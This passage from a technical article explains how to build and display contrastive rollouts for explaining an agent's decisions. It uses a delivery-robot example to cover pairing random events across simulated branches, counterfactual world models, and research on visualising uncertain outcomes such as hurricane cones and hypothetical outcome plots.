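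Comparing two actions on one occasion requires keeping everything the actions don't affect the same. In an example from *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, a robot grasps an object from a different direction. This should change how the object moves, but not its mass or friction. If those change too, the difference the viewer sees is partly due to them and not only to the robot's decision.

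### Pairing the branches in a simulator

If X is the number of steps over the ramp and Y the number along the corridor, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y vary together. Among trips without a fall, X and Y each have a variance of 16. With separate draws, the covariance is 0 and the difference has a variance of 32, which is a standard deviation of about 5.7 steps around an average of 6. With a shared draw, the covariance is 16 and the difference has a variance of 0. Pairing doesn't change the average difference, but it lets us estimate that average precisely with fewer simulations.

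Pairing does little to reduce the variance that falls cause, though, because the corridor has no corresponding event to pair them with. With falls included, the difference in return has a variance of 1,180 with separate draws and 1,151 with a shared crowd, a reduction of only 2 per cent.

A simulator generates the same sequence of random numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. Giving two branches the same seed is the obvious way to pair them, but their chance events match only while both branches use the numbers for the same purposes in the same order. Suppose that on the ramp the simulator uses the first number to determine whether the robot falls (a number below 0.1 means it does) and the second to determine whether there is a crowd (a number below 0.5 means there is). The robot can't fall in the corridor, so there the simulator uses the first number for the crowd.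 If the sequence starts with 0.3 and 0.8, the robot meets a crowd only in the corridor.

Over many seeds, the ramp would look slower in 28 per cent of the pairs without a fall, which is slightly worse than with separate draws. Every fall would also be paired with a crowded corridor trip, because a number below 0.1 is also below 0.5. COViz could have the same problem, because even if reloading its saved state also restores the random numbers, the branches stop matching as soon as one uses an extra number.

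*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for simulated epidemics. It uses a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected. Each stream moves to a new position at every time step, and each simulated person has a fixed place in it, so an extra draw in one scenario doesn't change the other draws. The delivery robot would need one stream for falls and another for crowds.

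They compared this method with a shared seed in a simulated programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. When the programme reached 10 per cent of births, the matched numbers gave an equally precise estimate of the deaths prevented with 1/38 as many runs. When it reached 90 per cent, they needed a third as many. Pairing therefore helps most when the two scenarios are similar, which is also when random variation can most easily hide the difference between them.

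Another test simulated continuing or ending a circumcision programme that reduces HIV infections. In many runs with a shared seed, continuing the programme appeared to cause infections. This happened in very few runs with matched random numbers, and in those the effect could be real, since one change can start a chain of events among people who infect one another. Matching reduced the number of runs needed 24-fold after 5 years but only 1.4-fold after 50, as the programme came to affect most of the simulated people. Pairing may similarly help little by the end of a long rollout.

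Matching random numbers by time step can also fail. The robot reaches the door at step 6 by the ramp and at step 12 by the corridor. If the simulator draws a number when the robot arrives to determine whether there is a crowd, the two trips get different numbers, and the ramp again looks slower in a quarter of pairs. To prevent this, the simulator has to draw once for the whole morning. That assumes a crowd at step 6 is still there at step 12, and the builder has to check this at the real door.

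### Reusing the random numbers of a world model

Learned world models that generate video also use random numbers. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing the numbers from the fact branch and reusing them in the foil branch. The model generated the fact branch itself, so the program can store the exact numbers instead of inferring them from the video.

This also makes it possible to test the model, because anything the action couldn't have affected should look the same in both branches. If a parked car changes colour in the foil branch, the model has made an error, whereas in unpaired videos the change could be due to chance. The test doesn't work when the action moves the camera, because the whole picture may then change. Ma and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid world and have not yet published results for a full video model.

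However, using the same random numbers in both branches doesn't guarantee that the same events happen in both. A network might map the same number to a crowded doorway after one action and an empty one after the other, and still predict the correct frequency of crowds after each action.

### What records of past behaviour can't settle

*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves that this ambiguity remains however accurate the model is and however much ordinary data it learns from. For each occasion, the data contain only the outcome of the action the agent took, so they never show what another action would have led to under the same chance events.

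In the paper's example, U is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Action a has the outcome Y(a) = U, and action a′ follows one of two possible rules, Y(a′) = U or Y(a′) = 1 − U. Both rules spread the outcomes of a′ evenly between 0 and 1, so the records look the same. But if a has just produced 0.9, a′ would have produced 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second.

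The same thing could happen at the delivery door. Suppose it has one entrance for robots from the corridor and another for robots from the ramp. A crowd might block both entrances on half of all mornings, in which case the ramp always saves 6 steps. Or a crowd might block exactly one entrance each morning. The ramp would then save 14 steps on mornings when the corridor trip takes 20, and lose 2 steps on mornings when it takes 12. Either way, half the trips on each route are late, so trip records can't show which is true.

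The average saving is 6 steps in both cases, so records are enough to estimate it if they cover both routes and nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of route and the length of the trip. To work out the saving on a single occasion, the builder also needs to know something else, such as how the door works. The designer of a hand-built simulator writes in an answer for single occasions, whereas a generative model acquires one as a by-product of training, and the accuracy of the model's ordinary predictions is no evidence that this answer is right.

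### Structural causal models and the Gumbel-max assumption

Earlier researchers filled this gap with structural causal models. Such a model writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a random influence U:

next state = f(state, action, U).

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with Alice, who takes a job at one of two companies and later wonders about the other. U stands for everything about the companies that her choice can't affect. To work out what would have happened, a program infers U from what did happen, changes the action, and computes the outcome again with the same U.

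If a corridor trip took 20 steps and f contains one crowd for both routes, the program infers that there was a crowd and that a ramp trip without a fall would have taken 14 steps. The corridor trip gives no evidence about whether the robot would have fallen on the ramp, so the chance of a fall remains 10 per cent. Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging such answers over many observed occasions gives the correct average for the alternative action, provided the model fits the environment, so checking the averages can't show whether f pairs the two routes' chance events wrongly.

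The answer depends on f, and many versions of f fit the same probabilities. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 after the agent's action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after the alternative. One possible f divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. A random point on the line determines the outcome. The second outcome occurred, so the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative the same point leads to the third outcome. If the fourth outcome's segment comes before the third's, the probabilities stay the same, but the point leads to the fourth outcome instead.

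The third outcome is an odd answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called *counterfactual stability*, which lets the result change from the observed outcome to another only if the alternative action raises the ratio of the other outcome's probability to the observed one's.

Their *Gumbel-max* model meets this condition. It gives every possible outcome i a random bonus g_i, drawn from a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

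log p_i + g_i,

where p_i is the outcome's probability. A different action changes the probabilities but not the bonuses. In the example, the second outcome would have occurred again with a probability of 77 per cent, and the fourth would have occurred instead with a probability of 23 per cent.

Gumbel-max can give different answers for the same door depending on how the builder describes the outcomes. If the outcomes are "crowd" and "no crowd", both routes meet the same crowd in the simulation, because each outcome has the same probability on both routes. If the simulator records only arrival times, the corridor's outcomes are 12 and 20 and the ramp's are 6 and 14. The routes then have no outcome in common, so Gumbel-max samples their times independently, and the ramp appears slower in a quarter of cases.

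Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found another questionable result. In their example, Gumbel-max raises an outcome's probability from its ordinary value of 0.6 to 0.65, although the outcome could have occurred on the observed occasion and didn't. They argue that failing to occur shouldn't make an outcome more likely.

Their own method calculates the range of answers from all causal models that fit the probabilities. In this example the range runs from 0 to 1, so the data alone don't narrow it. It narrows to exactly 0.6 when they add counterfactual stability and a second assumption that forbids such increases. A narrow range can therefore depend heavily on assumptions, and the viewer should see which ones.

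*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. Its method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to the desired result under every model in the range. This standard is suitable for telling a doctor or an operator that a different decision would have prevented a failure.

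For continuous measurements such as blood pressure, *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) uses models in which each observed change corresponds to exactly one value of U, so a program can calculate U instead of estimating it. With several random influences, the pairing is generally still ambiguous. The paper shows that the pairing becomes unique for a class of models in which each measurement has its own random influence, but the example of U and 1 − U shows that the influence must also work in the same direction under every action.

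### Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler method for physical systems. It takes the outcome that occurred and adds the difference that the world model predicts between the two actions:

estimated outcome of a′ = observed outcome of a + μ(a′) − μ(a),

where μ is the model's average prediction for each action in the state where the agent chose. For the robot, the averages are 16 steps for the corridor and 10 for a ramp trip without a fall. After a corridor trip of 20 steps, the estimate for the ramp is 20 + 10 − 16 = 14. This is correct if one crowd blocks both entrances, but if a crowd always blocks exactly one of them, the true answer is 6.

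The correction works when the hidden influence changes the outcome by about the same amount under either action. The paper measures departures from this with the ratio

ρ = Var(Y(a′) − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a′)).

The correction is exact when the ratio is 0, provided the averages are accurate. It is more accurate than the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome when the ratio is below 1, and less accurate when the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 0 if a crowd blocks both entrances and 4 if it always blocks exactly one.

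The ratio is often small in physics. For example, a current and a boat's engine push the boat separately, and over a short time each changes the other's effect only by moving the boat to a slightly different place. The paper proves that the remaining error, as a share of the variation caused by the hidden influence, shrinks at least as fast as the square of the time covered. Halving a short interval therefore divides the upper limit on that share by about four.

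| What the correction needs | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden influence adds its own force | A current pushes a boat | A worn motor delivers only part of each command |
| No uncertain contact during the step | An arm moves freely through the air | A pusher may or may not touch a block |
| Measurements in which the effects add up | Positions | Raw pixels |
| Past choices used only recorded information and independent chance | An autopilot steers from the recorded camera | A skipper feels the current and steers against it |
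| The records include actions like the foil | Exploration covers the full range of the rudder | The autopilot has never turned hard and the viewer asks about a hard turn |

The researchers tested the correction in simulators, where they could rerun each event with a different action and the same hidden disturbance. The world models worked from images and learned only from ordinary data. On four tasks (a robot hand, a ball and cup, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the models explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variation in the true alternative outcomes without the correction and 86 to 96 per cent with it.

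A predictor that knew the true simulator but not the observed outcome scored only 49 to 51 per cent, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average. When the researchers gave the correction an outcome from a different event, its score fell to between −15 and 6 per cent. The gain therefore came from knowing what had happened in the event itself. For an underwater vehicle, the models needed sixteen times more data to reach 90 to 94 per cent.

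These scores apply to physical quantities, such as joint angles, that a second model estimates from the image features. Training that model requires images labelled with the true values. The correction reached 73 to 94 per cent on the first four tasks when applied directly to the image features.

The method failed where the theory predicted. For a fault that scaled every command, as a worn motor does, the correction lowered the score from about 41 per cent to about −12 per cent. For the speed of a block that a robot might touch, the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact averages. It also failed for the cosine of a vehicle's pitch, which is the same whether the nose points up or down. Applied to raw pixels, it left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat. To show a video, a builder should therefore correct the positions first and draw the picture from them.

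Ordinary records can reveal some of these problems in advance. If outcomes vary much more after one action than after another, as when a worn motor responds less consistently to large commands, the correction is unsafe. Similar variation doesn't prove that the correction is safe, because one action's outcome could depend on U and the other's on 1 − U, which vary equally.

The larger obstacle for contrastive rollouts is that the paper applies the correction only to single steps, not to longer runs. Applying an observed deviation to later steps helps only if its cause persists, as a steady current does. The correction can therefore give a good answer to "Where would the boat be now if it had steered left?", but there is no evidence yet that it can produce a reliable rollout of a hundred steps.

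### Why a wrong pairing can be good enough for training

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, November 2026) uses paired runs to train agents. A model edits a recorded run to show what other actions would have led to under the same chance events. Comparing the returns helps the agent learn which successes came from its actions and which from luck.

They built such models in two ways. In the first, they trained a model on pairs of runs that a simulator generated with the same random events. In the second, which needed no pairs, they trained an ordinary image-generating world model, worked backwards from a recorded outcome to the random numbers that would have produced it, and generated a new outcome from the same numbers with a different action.

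They tested the second way on the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles in the edited runs differed from the recorded ones about a quarter as much as those in runs the model generated from scratch. Agents trained with the edited runs hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles, while agents trained with the runs generated from scratch hit 7.9 per cent, although the second group's results varied widely between training runs. The game is an easy case for pairing because the obstacles don't depend on what the player does, so the right alternative run clearly contains the same cacti and birds.

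Kim and colleagues also prove that training doesn't need the true pairing. Any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives the correct learning signal on average, and a poor choice of model only makes that signal noisier. But someone viewing an explanation looks at one pair and takes it as what would have happened, so a pairing that is good enough to train an agent can still give a false account of an incident.

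### When to pair, and what to tell the viewer

In a simulator, events that the action can't influence, such as the weather, the crowd or the arrival of other orders, should be the same in both branches. Events that happen in only one branch, such as a fall on the ramp, have to vary from run to run. Other drivers should have the same habits in both branches but respond to what the agent does in each. As a basic check, the simulator's builder can run both branches with the same action, which should produce identical rollouts.

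If the fact comes from a real recording, the builder should look for records of the chance events. A camera at the door would show whether there was a crowd, and the program could then put that crowd into the ramp trip. Without such evidence, the builder would be safer answering the average question, or trying several plausible pairings and showing how far the answers differ. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly recommends showing uncertainty, or a range of answers, when nobody can verify the assumptions behind a single imagined run.

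The label should also match the method. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training world models, uses "strict counterfactual" only for branches that start from a fully recorded run and keep its outside circumstances fixed. It uses "action intervention" for a branch that starts from the same state and changes the action. COViz's foil branches fit the second description unless the builder also pairs the random events. Viewers need to know which parts of the alternative are assumptions, but they don't need these terms. For a 20-step corridor trip with no record of the crowd, the caption could read: "Without a fall, the ramp trip would have taken 14 steps if the same crowd had delayed it, and 6 if not. We can't tell which from our records."

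## Showing that one action can have several outcomes

Even when both branches have the same random events, a single pair of rollouts shows only one of the things that could happen. If there is no crowd, the viewer sees either the usual ramp delivery, which returns 14, or the one-in-ten fall, which returns −103. To judge the robot's choice of the corridor, which returns 8, the viewer needs to know both ramp outcomes and how likely they are.

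| Display | What the viewer sees for the ramp | What it makes clear | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | A delivery after 6 steps | What usually happens | The ramp is safe and the robot chose badly |
| Five random runs | Five deliveries, 59% of the time | How much common outcomes vary | Whatever is missing can't happen |
| Average | A return of 2.3 | Which action is better on average | Every trip returns about 2.3 |
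| Percentile band | 14 only (middle 50%), or −103 to 14 (middle 90%) | The usual range | Nothing happens outside the band |
| Best and worst case | A delivery beside a fall | What is at stake | The two are equally likely |
| Probability tree | A split at step 3 into 90% and 10% | The odds, and where the futures part | With many splits, the viewer loses track of the odds |
| Animated samples | One trip after another, about one in ten with a fall | How often each outcome happens | The action that wins more often is better |

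### The most likely path

van der Waa and colleagues offer a single path as the way to summarise a future that depends on chance. Wherever an action could lead to several next states, their program takes the most probable one. The robot on the ramp therefore always delivers after six steps, and its choice of the corridor looks foolish.

This display would show a fall only if a fall were more likely than not. The viewer therefore sees the same quick delivery before and after the warehouse repairs the ramp, even though the repair makes the corridor the wrong choice. Small risks can also add up without appearing. If each of ten steps carried a 10 per cent risk of a fall, the robot would get across only 35 per cent of the time, but the display would still show a safe crossing.

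A program that takes the most likely step each time may not follow the most likely path. Suppose an action leads to state A with a probability of 0.6 and to state B with a probability of 0.4. State A has three equally likely continuations, and state B has only one. The program goes to A and follows a path with a probability of 0.2, although the path through B has a probability of 0.4.

The wording can make this worse, because the template that turns a path into a sentence introduces the path's outcomes with "This will cause me", which sounds certain. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain as an alternative to the single path. Here, that means a diagram of the states the agent might visit, with the probability of each move between them. A single path is adequate when chance hardly affects the result, as in the empty corridor.

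### How many random runs are enough

Random runs at least give a fall some chance of appearing. The chance that n ramp trips include no fall is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five trips. It takes 29 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For an event with probability p, the number needed is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

After the repair, when the robot falls one time in 50, it takes 149 trips.

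A sample that includes a fall can still give the wrong comparison. If only one of 29 ramp trips ends in a fall, the average return is about 10, and the ramp still looks better than the corridor.

| Ramp trips simulated | Chance of no fall | Chance that the ramp's average beats the corridor's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 59% |
| 29 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 6% |
| 150 | Almost 0 | 1% |

Viewers don't have to watch 150 trips. The program can simulate as many as it needs to work out the odds and the averages, and the builder can then choose a few that match those odds to show the viewer. A set of ten ramp trips with exactly one fall represents the ramp better than ten trips picked at random, which include no fall 35 per cent of the time and two or more falls 26 per cent of the time.

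### Averages, bands and trees

The robot bases its choice on the average, so an explanation should include it. But no ramp trip returns 2.3 or takes the average time of 5.7 steps, and someone who sees only "corridor 8, ramp 2.3" may think that every ramp trip turns out slightly disappointing. A video can't sensibly show an average either, because a mix of 90% "across the ramp" and 10% "on the floor" isn't a state the robot can be in.

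The width a builder chooses for a percentile band can determine what the viewer concludes. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people acted as operators of an electricity grid and decided whether to cut the power before high winds could start a fire. People were more cautious when the forecast had a 95 per cent band than when it had a 50 per cent band. One likely reason is that they checked whether the band crossed the danger line. A 95 per cent band crosses that line when 2.5 per cent of the forecasts lie above it, whereas a 50 per cent band doesn't cross until 25 per cent do, so the choice of width implicitly sets how much risk is acceptable.

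At the fork, the middle 50 per cent of ramp trips all return 14, so that band leaves out the fall. The middle 90 per cent run from −103 to 14, a range that includes the fall but also covers returns such as −40 and −60, which never happen. After the repair, even a 95 per cent band leaves out the fall, because it cuts off the lowest 2.5 per cent of trips and only 2 per cent end in a fall.

Builders also need to label what the band measures. After 10,000 simulated ramp trips, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average return would run from about 1.6 to 3.0. A viewer could easily mistake this narrow range for the range of returns a single trip might give. According to the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), one study found that intervals for an average can mislead people more than intervals for individual outcomes.

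A probability tree avoids most of these problems at the fork. The ramp branch splits at the third step, where 90 per cent of trips continue to a delivery and 10 per cent end in a fall. This is probably the clearest still picture of the decision. Adding the crowd to each surviving branch is manageable, but ten independent events with two results each would produce 1,024 endings. The builder then has to merge endings that matter equally to the viewer, such as all on-time deliveries.

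### Experiments with animated outcomes

A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, so the viewer can see how often something happens instead of reading it off a scale. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested this on 288 people recruited online. The plots showed made-up measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. A third of the participants saw animations with a new frame every 0.4 seconds, a third saw error bars that covered 95 per cent of the measurements, and the rest saw violin plots, whose width shows how common each value is.

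Participants estimated the average of one chemical and how often a vial contained more of one chemical than another. The table gives the average size of their errors.

| Question | Animated outcomes | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a chemical whose level varied widely | 9.6 ppm | 4.2 ppm | 2.1 ppm |
| How often B is higher than A (four tasks) | 9 to 13 points | 35 to 63 points | 38 to 60 points |
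| How often B is higher than both A and C | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

Animation has a very large advantage for comparing quantities. In one task, the levels of A and B rose and fell together, and only the animation showed this, because each frame showed both levels from the same vial. Two rollouts that share their random events are linked in the same way, and separate bands for the fact and the foil would hide that link.

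However, the test was somewhat unfair to the still pictures. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have plotted the difference between A and B directly, and that the easiest display for any specific question is one that shows the answer. A builder who knows that the viewer wants to compare the ramp with the corridor can plot the difference between the two.

The animation also helps most with judging which route does better more often, and at the fork that question gives the wrong answer. A viewer who counts perfectly will find that the ramp does better in nine frames out of ten. The robot's loss in the tenth frame shows up in the average, which people estimated worst from animations when outcomes varied widely. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review, gives examples of patterns that disappear when a plot shows samples with a lot of variation. That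 is useful when the pattern might be a fluke, but the robot's choice rests on a real difference of 5.7 points, which nobody could see among returns that range from −103 to 14. An animation of the two routes therefore needs the two averages beside it.

Another problem is that rollouts take longer to watch than still pictures, because each one is a video. Participants typically watched about 89 frames per task, which takes 36 seconds when each frame is a still picture. At half a second per step, 29 pairs of trips would last almost three minutes if each pair ran until the corridor robot arrived. The builder can shorten this by showing only how each trip ends, or by running many trips on the screen at once.

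Choosing the frames instead of drawing them at random also helps. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used animations that showed 20 outcomes, spaced evenly through the distribution, and repeated every eight seconds. Twenty ramp trips chosen this way would always include two falls. For the repaired ramp, the builder would need 50 trips to show one fall in the right proportion.

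### Hurricane cones and individual tracks

The largest body of evidence on how to show uncertain paths comes from hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that widens along the storm's expected route. The cone is based on past forecast errors, and the centre of the storm stays inside it about two-thirds of the time. The alternative is to draw several individual tracks the storm might take.

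Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed 179 students a hurricane forecast drawn either as a cone or as a set of tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70 per cent thought it showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the tracks. A wider cone means only that the forecast is less certain. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026) describes a survey in Florida and Georgia in which an updated cone helped people find the areas under a storm watch. The updated cone didn't raise their perception of the risk or make them more likely to plan to avoid danger, and the researchers suspect that people are still confused about what the cone's width means.

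Individual tracks lead to a different mistake. In another experiment, Padilla and colleagues asked 43 students which of two oil rigs a hurricane would damage more. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. Students wrongly chose the rig further out in 12 of 688 trials when the closer rig lay on a track, and in 304 of 688 when the rig further out did. The tracks were only a sample of possible routes, but students treated a place on a track as if it were in special danger. The effect was just as clear in a repeat with 35 students who could also answer that the damage would be equal.

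A viewer could misread sample rollouts in the same way. If one of ten simulated cars passes close to a parked van, that van will look at risk and the van next to it will look safe, but a different sample might show the opposite.

People shown a cone also tend to treat its edge as the end of the danger. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, compared a cone with 18 small squares that moved along possible storm tracks. In one experiment, eight students decided whether to evacuate towns along a coast. They evacuated towns beyond the cone's edge 8 per cent of the time when shown the cone and 39 per cent when shown the moving squares. The experiment didn't put a price on evacuations or damage, so it doesn't show that 39 per cent was the better rate. But 8 per cent seems low for an area where a third of the tracks were expected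 to fall.

Another experiment, with 39 students, compared the moving squares with still lines. Evacuation rates for the outlying towns were about the same, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from seeing individual paths, with little or none from the movement. Witt and Clegg also coloured some squares red for a severe storm and others orange for a moderate one. People evacuated more towns near the red squares and fewer near the orange ones. A builder could likewise use colour to mark the runs that end in a fall.

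*Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023) later supported these results. People again saw more risk beyond the cone when they watched individual tracks, and their judgements depended on whether the tracks formed one cluster or two. The effect of clusters matters for the ramp, where outcomes form two clusters with nothing in between.

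A display can fall between showing every run and showing only a summary. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested such displays with forecasts of deaths from a disease, in experiments with 695 and 389 people. One design sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and showed one from each group, including outliers. It was the best at helping people predict what would happen, and they were less surprised by the real outcome. Charts that summarise more heavily may win more trust, so a viewer's trust is a poor sign that a display has informed them well.

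That design gives each group one line, however many forecasts the group contains. Ramp trips form two groups, so the viewer would see one delivery and one fall, and might reasonably conclude that they are equally likely. To work for the ramp, the design would need to label each line with the share of runs it represents.

All these experiments used forecasts or measurements rather than an agent's simulated futures, and none asked people to judge whether someone had made a good decision. They are good evidence about how people read ranges and samples, but the recommendations for contrastive rollouts are extrapolations from them.

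### Choosing unlikely futures on purpose

Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* that showing only the most likely path can miss important futures that are unlikely but carry a high reward or a high risk. They propose dividing the possible next states into groups that mean something to the user and training an extra network for each group. Each network estimates the Q-value of an action if the next state falls in its group. The user can then see the value and probability of each kind of future.

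The test case is a power company that has to place supply vehicles in three areas before an accident causes an outage. The agent puts 15 vehicles in each area. Suppose a user suggests 20 in the first area, 15 in the second and 10 in the third. The extra networks show that the user's plan would fully cover any accident confined to the first area, which the agent's plan would not. But it would leave the third area short of vehicles in the worst accidents there and in those that hit all three areas. A single Q-value for each plan would show which plan the agent prefers, but not this trade-off.

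Tsuchiya and colleagues didn't test the method on users. It divides up only the next step, so it suits decisions whose consequences appear immediately. Training four extra networks took about five times as long as training the agent alone. A builder who already has rollouts can skip the networks and group the finished runs instead.

To find out which groups deserve a place in the explanation, the builder can split the difference between the two actions into parts:

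foil's average − fact's average = Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ − R_fact),

where pᵢ is the probability of group i after the foil, Rᵢ is that group's average return and R_fact is the average return of the agent's own choice. For the ramp, the deliveries contribute 0.9 × (14 − 8) = 5.4 and the falls 0.1 × (−103 − 8) = −11.1, which adds up to −5.7. The fall is the less likely outcome, but it accounts for the robot's choice, so the viewer has to see it. After the repair, the falls contribute only −2.2 against 5.9 for the deliveries.

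This calculation also limits cherry-picking, because a one-in-a-million crash after an action the car rejected would normally add very little to the difference. The builder should also search both branches equally hard for rare disasters, because the action the agent chose may lead to one too.

Each unusual clip needs a label that gives its probability and says why it was chosen. The probability should refer to the kind of outcome, such as "a trip that ends in a fall", because any exact sequence of positions and speeds in a detailed simulator is extremely unlikely. Giving the odds for both outcomes in the same form, such as 1 trip in 10 and 9 trips in 10, makes them easier to compare. People seem to want the numbers. In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (2025), nearly 90 per cent of respondents preferred forecasts with at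 least some percentages to forecasts in words only.

An outcome that never occurred in the simulations shouldn't be labelled impossible. Thirty trips without a fall are still compatible with an almost one in ten risk of falling on each trip.

The simulator's reliability is separate from the odds it produces. A label might give the risk of a fall as 1 in 10 and add that confidence in this figure is low because the simulator's builders had little data about the ramp. Fygenson and colleagues tested this combination in three experiments with 923 people in total, using wind forecasts with a band and a rating of the forecasters' confidence. People took the rating into account in their decisions, and some ratings shown visually, through features such as colour or blur, worked about as well as ratings in words.

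### Foils that a planner has barely simulated

Some agents simulate futures themselves before they act, and it is tempting to reuse those simulations in the explanation. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method that strong chess and Go programs have used, builds a tree of possible actions and their results. It keeps count of how often it has tried each action and what the average return was. A common version gives the next simulation to the action with the highest value of

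average return + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that action, N is the total number of simulations and c sets how much it explores. The second term grows slowly for a neglected action, so the planner returns to it occasionally, but most simulations go to the actions that already look good.

The rejected action, which is the one the viewer asks about, therefore has the least evidence behind it. Its average also tends to be too low. The planner tries an action more often after lucky early results, which corrects the average, but it tries other actions after unlucky ones, so the low average remains. Suppose a planner has an accurate model of the repaired ramp and one of its first five ramp trips ends in a fall. The average is then −9.4, although the true figure is 11.7, and the planner may recommend the corridor without trying the ramp much more. There is about a 10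 per cent chance that at least one of the first five trips ends in a fall.

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to correct this. Its planner assigns passengers to vehicles in a transport service, and a dispatcher can ask for more information about an alternative vehicle. The program finds that alternative in the existing search tree and simulates more futures from there in a new search. This also gives the planner a chance to find good later decisions for the alternative. In the original search, it had looked for such decisions mainly after its own choice.

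The program then fills in a written answer with an average, a range and a percentage. In one example, the planner has simulated about 150 futures, the average delay is 23 minutes, with a range of 19 to 27, and the vehicle is late about 10 per cent of the time. This is compact, but the 23-minute average covers only the late trips, and a hurried dispatcher might expect the passenger to be 23 minutes late.

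An and colleagues calculate the percentage from the points in the search tree. The planner visits promising parts of the tree more often, so the share of late arrivals in the tree isn't the probability that the passenger will be late, and may well be lower. To estimate that probability, the program should stop searching, keep each vehicle's plan fixed and run the same number of new simulations for both vehicles, in which only chance varies.

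In a survey, 82 people rated these written answers as more understandable, satisfying and complete than a map or a picture of the search tree, and more helpful for judging the planner's reliability. They found the map more understandable than the tree, which is a reason not to show dispatchers a planner's raw tree. The survey didn't compare answers with and without the extra search, and it collected opinions without testing what people had understood.

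If the extra search shows that the foil was better after all, the explanation has to include that result. It should also include the original counts, because the corrected averages can't explain the decision the way "the planner tried the ramp five times and stopped after a fall" does.

### Deciding on the runs and the display

The number of simulations should depend on how rare an event can be and still change the answer. Suppose the first few ramp trips all succeed, so the ramp leads by 6 points, and the worst event the builder can think of, a fall, would lower a trip's return by 117. Falls would cancel the lead if they happened in 6/117, or 5.1 per cent, of trips. At that rate, it takes 57 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. If none of the 57 ends in a fall, the risk is probably too small to reverse the result.

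Once the rare event has appeared, the builder can estimate how many runs the comparison itself needs:

n ≈ (2σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference between the two averages and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. For the ramp, σ is 35.1 and Δ is 5.7, which gives about 150 pairs. A builder who used this formula after five successful trips would get a σ of zero and stop far too early, so the check for rare events has to come first. The builder should also fix the number in advance, like the rule for ending a rollout. If no affordable number of runs can separate the two actions, the explanation shouldn't name a winner.

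The display then depends on how the outcomes are distributed. If nearly all runs look alike and no rare outcome matters, showing one run is enough. If there are a few distinct outcomes, the builder can show one clip of each with its share of the runs, or a small probability tree. If outcomes vary continuously, such as the path of a car through traffic, 10 or 20 runs spaced evenly through the distribution work better than a random handful. Any important outcome too rare to appear among them needs a separate labelled clip. The two averages belong beside all of these displays, because the agent compares them.

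For the fork, a good solution is to show ten semi-transparent robots going over the ramp and ten going along the corridor at the same time, with a note that each is a separate possible trip. At step 3, one robot on the ramp falls and turns red. The other nine arrive at step 6, and all ten in the corridor arrive at step 12. The ten ramp returns average exactly 2.3, and the viewer sees the odds and the size of the loss in a few seconds.

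## Choosing between raw states and summarized outcomes

An animation of ten robots on the ramp and ten in the corridor shows how each trip ends, but the viewer still has to judge whether one fall outweighs nine faster deliveries. An outcome summary can answer this question by showing how much each kind of event contributes to the robot's return. It can also mislead, because someone has to decide which events to include.

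The options range from a video of every step to a single sentence. Shorter displays save the viewer work, but they also give the builder more control over what the viewer notices.

### Video and full states

A video needs no predefined categories, so it can reveal problems the designers never thought of. Someone watching the corridor trip might notice that the robot scrapes the wall, even though the designers set no penalty for scraping it.

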